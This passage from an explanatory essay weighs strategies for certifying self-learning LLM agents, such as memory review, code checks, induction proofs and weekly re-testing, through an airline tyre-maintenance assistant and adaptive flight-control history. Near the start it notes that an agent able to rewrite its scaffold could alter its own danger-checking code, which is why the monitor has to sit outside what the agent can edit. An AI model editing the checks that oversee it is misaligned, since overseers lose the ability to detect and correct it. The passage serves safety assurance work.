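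The researchers also tried giving EVOLVE a fixed list of risk categories instead of letting it analyze each case itself. The share of correct alarms fell from 90% to 54%. Fixed definitions are easier to verify but apparently suit open-ended work poorly. A monitor that revises its own definitions, however, is another learning system that needs assurance. If an agent can rewrite its scaffold, the monitor must also be outside the files the agent can edit. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* warns that in such agents even the code that checks for danger can change.

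The airline can still reduce the problem by narrowing the task. It could have the assistant express every decision that affects safety as a choice the code can check, and send questions like the one about the noise to an engineer. This would make the assistant safer but less useful.

### Proving something about the learner

The strategies so far try to remove, review or contain the learning. A manufacturer could also try to show that the learning itself is safe. One way is to test an agent over many complete histories, each with its own accumulated memory, but the evidence covers nothing longer than the longest history tested. A proof about single updates could cover longer histories.

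In the earlier notation, the memory changes according to *m*′ = *U*(*m*, *x*, *y*). Suppose a safety property *P* holds for the memory at approval, and engineers can show for every possible memory, input and output that

if P(m) holds, then P(U(m, x, y)) also holds.

The property then holds after any number of jobs. An assessor can use this reasoning, called induction, to certify a system for memories that do not exist yet.

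The tyre example permits such a proof if the assistant's memory contains only a wear rate *r* for each wheel. Let *r* start at 0.05 mm and change only by the rule

new r = the larger of the old r and the latest measured rate.

Conventional code keeps a tyre with tread *d* only if *d* − 4*r* is at least 1 mm, where *r* is the stored wear rate. The stored rate can never fall, so for a given tread depth an update can turn "keep" into "replace" but not the reverse. The assistant can learn that the left tyre wears fast, but it has no place to store the remark about the extra day.

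The proof has two drawbacks. If someone mistakenly enters a rate of 0.5 mm, the code requires 3 mm of tread and rejects sound tyres until a person corrects the record. The proof also guarantees only that learning never makes the rule more lenient, so a tyre that wears faster than any measured so far could still fall below the limit.

Control engineers have done similar work on adaptive controllers. In *Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, Tiwari (2010) formally verified a method for controlling aircraft in adverse conditions by stating its assumptions and guarantees as formulas and solving them by computer. The redesigned X-15 controller by Dydek and colleagues also has a stability guarantee, which assumes that damage takes certain forms and that engineers know how far the tail can move. For its Space Launch System rocket, NASA deliberately chose a simple adaptive method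 that engineers could relate to classical measures of stability. In 2013 it tested the method on an F/A-18 fighter in more than 100 rocket-like manoeuvres.

No one can currently write down the property *P* for free-text notes in a form that a program could check, let alone prove that every possible note preserves it. The alternative is to test histories, but the order of events can affect the result. When Yang and colleagues gave EVOLVE the same cases in three different orders, its final accuracy was similar each time. When the easy cases came first, however, its accuracy started almost perfect and fell when the hard ones arrived, so a tester who stopped early would have overestimated it.

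The X-15 is also a warning against relying on tests alone. Jeb Orr, an engineer who took part in NASA's review, said that designers who relied only on simulation might not have found the oscillation that contributed to the accident. His team found it with an analytical method already available in the 1960s. No comparable analytical method exists for language models.

This strategy can cover memory well if the memory holds defined values, and self-modification if the agent chooses from a fixed set of tested edits. It can cover in-context learning and retrieval only as far as the test histories include long sessions and changing documents.

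### Renewing approval in service

Approval could also expire, like a pilot's type rating, unless the agent keeps passing checks. Suppose the airline copies the assistant with its current memory every week and asks the copy 200 questions whose right answer is "replace". At approval, the assistant wrongly answers "keep" 1% of the time. The airline suspends the assistant if the copy makes six or more such mistakes in a week.

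While the true rate stays at 1%, the chance of a false alarm is about 1.6% per week, which means roughly one false alarm every 14 months. If lenient notes raise the rate to 5%, the weekly check has about a 94% chance of catching the change. The assistant stays in service until the change is caught. If 20 of the week's jobs concern tyres that must come off, it wrongly keeps one of them on average. Daily checks would shorten this period but produce more false alarms.

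The questions must cover tyres like the one in the example, on aircraft with unusual wear, because two hundred questions about typical tyres might show no change. The weekly test also finds only lasting changes. If a session causes the assistant to make errors for an hour, the test will miss them. The airline would also need to review a sample of real conversations to find such errors.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It helps to decide what each check is for. Rushby (2009), in *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems*, argues that fixed standards work well in conservative fields, where they can draw on long experience, but probably less well where innovation moves faster than standards can incorporate experience. A safety case written for one system can address how that system changes.

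In a continuously updated safety case, some of the evidence comes from live data. The airline might claim that the assistant does not approve worn tyres, and cite the manual edition in use, the record of reviewed notes and the latest weekly result. If the weekly result is worse than the threshold, the claim loses its support and the airline has to act, for example by switching the memory off until an engineer has found the cause. Each claim needs a planned response as well as a threshold, or the safety case will only record the problem while the assistant keeps running.

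Live data can support only the claims that someone thought to measure. A dashboard for the X-15 might have shown that the controller was reliable over 65 flights, apart from two brief losses of roll control that seemed minor. Those two incidents were a better guide to what happened on the last flight than the controller's overall record.

### Choosing for the maintenance assistant

The strategies give different results for the 1.3 mm tyre and for the rest of the assistant's work.

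| Strategy | Result for the worn tyre | Main cost | Mechanisms covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the memory | Wrongly kept, unless the manual assumes fast wear | Loses useful notes | Memory and self-modification; retrieval by edition; in-context learning only between sessions |
| Review changes | Replaced, if the reviewer accepts the wear rate | About two hours of review a day, plus tests | Memory, self-modification and controlled documents |
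| Limit the effects | Replaced, with the cautious wear rate | Some sound tyres come off a day early | All four, for answers that code can check |
| Prove properties of the learner | Replaced, once someone has measured the wear | Memory limited to defined values; errors persist | Memory and self-modification, if tightly restricted |
| Renew approval | Possibly kept until the next check | Continual testing and some exposure | Lasting changes from documents, memory or code |

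The airline can combine these approaches. It could store wear rates as numbers under the rule that never lowers them, have ordinary code check every decision to keep a tyre, and admit written notes only after a weekly review and test. The assistant would forget each conversation, and a separate weekly check would look for changes the review missed. Most of this design's safety comes from ordinary code, while the language model finds documents, explains procedures and proposes notes.

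Critics can object that such control removes much of the reason for having a memory. How much depends on how long a note stays useful. If the airline releases notes once a week, a note waits three and a half days on average. A note that would be useful for 90 days keeps about 96% of its value, but one useful for only two days, such as a warning about a defect that mechanics will repair tomorrow, keeps about 14%.

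Weekly review therefore works for lasting facts about an aircraft but fails for urgent ones. Technicians could pass on the urgent ones themselves, in the current session or through the logbook, as they do now. But the assistant could no longer learn from a morning job in time for an afternoon one, which is the feature customers pay for in many commercial agents.

EVOLVE offers some evidence that controlling an agent's changes need not remove all their benefit. Yang and colleagues froze the tool library after it had grown, and a model with the frozen library was still more accurate than one that relied on reasoning alone. A developer could let an agent learn in a trial, review what it had accumulated and approve the result as a fixed version. The agent would keep what it learned in the trial but stop learning when it entered service, much like the runway detector.
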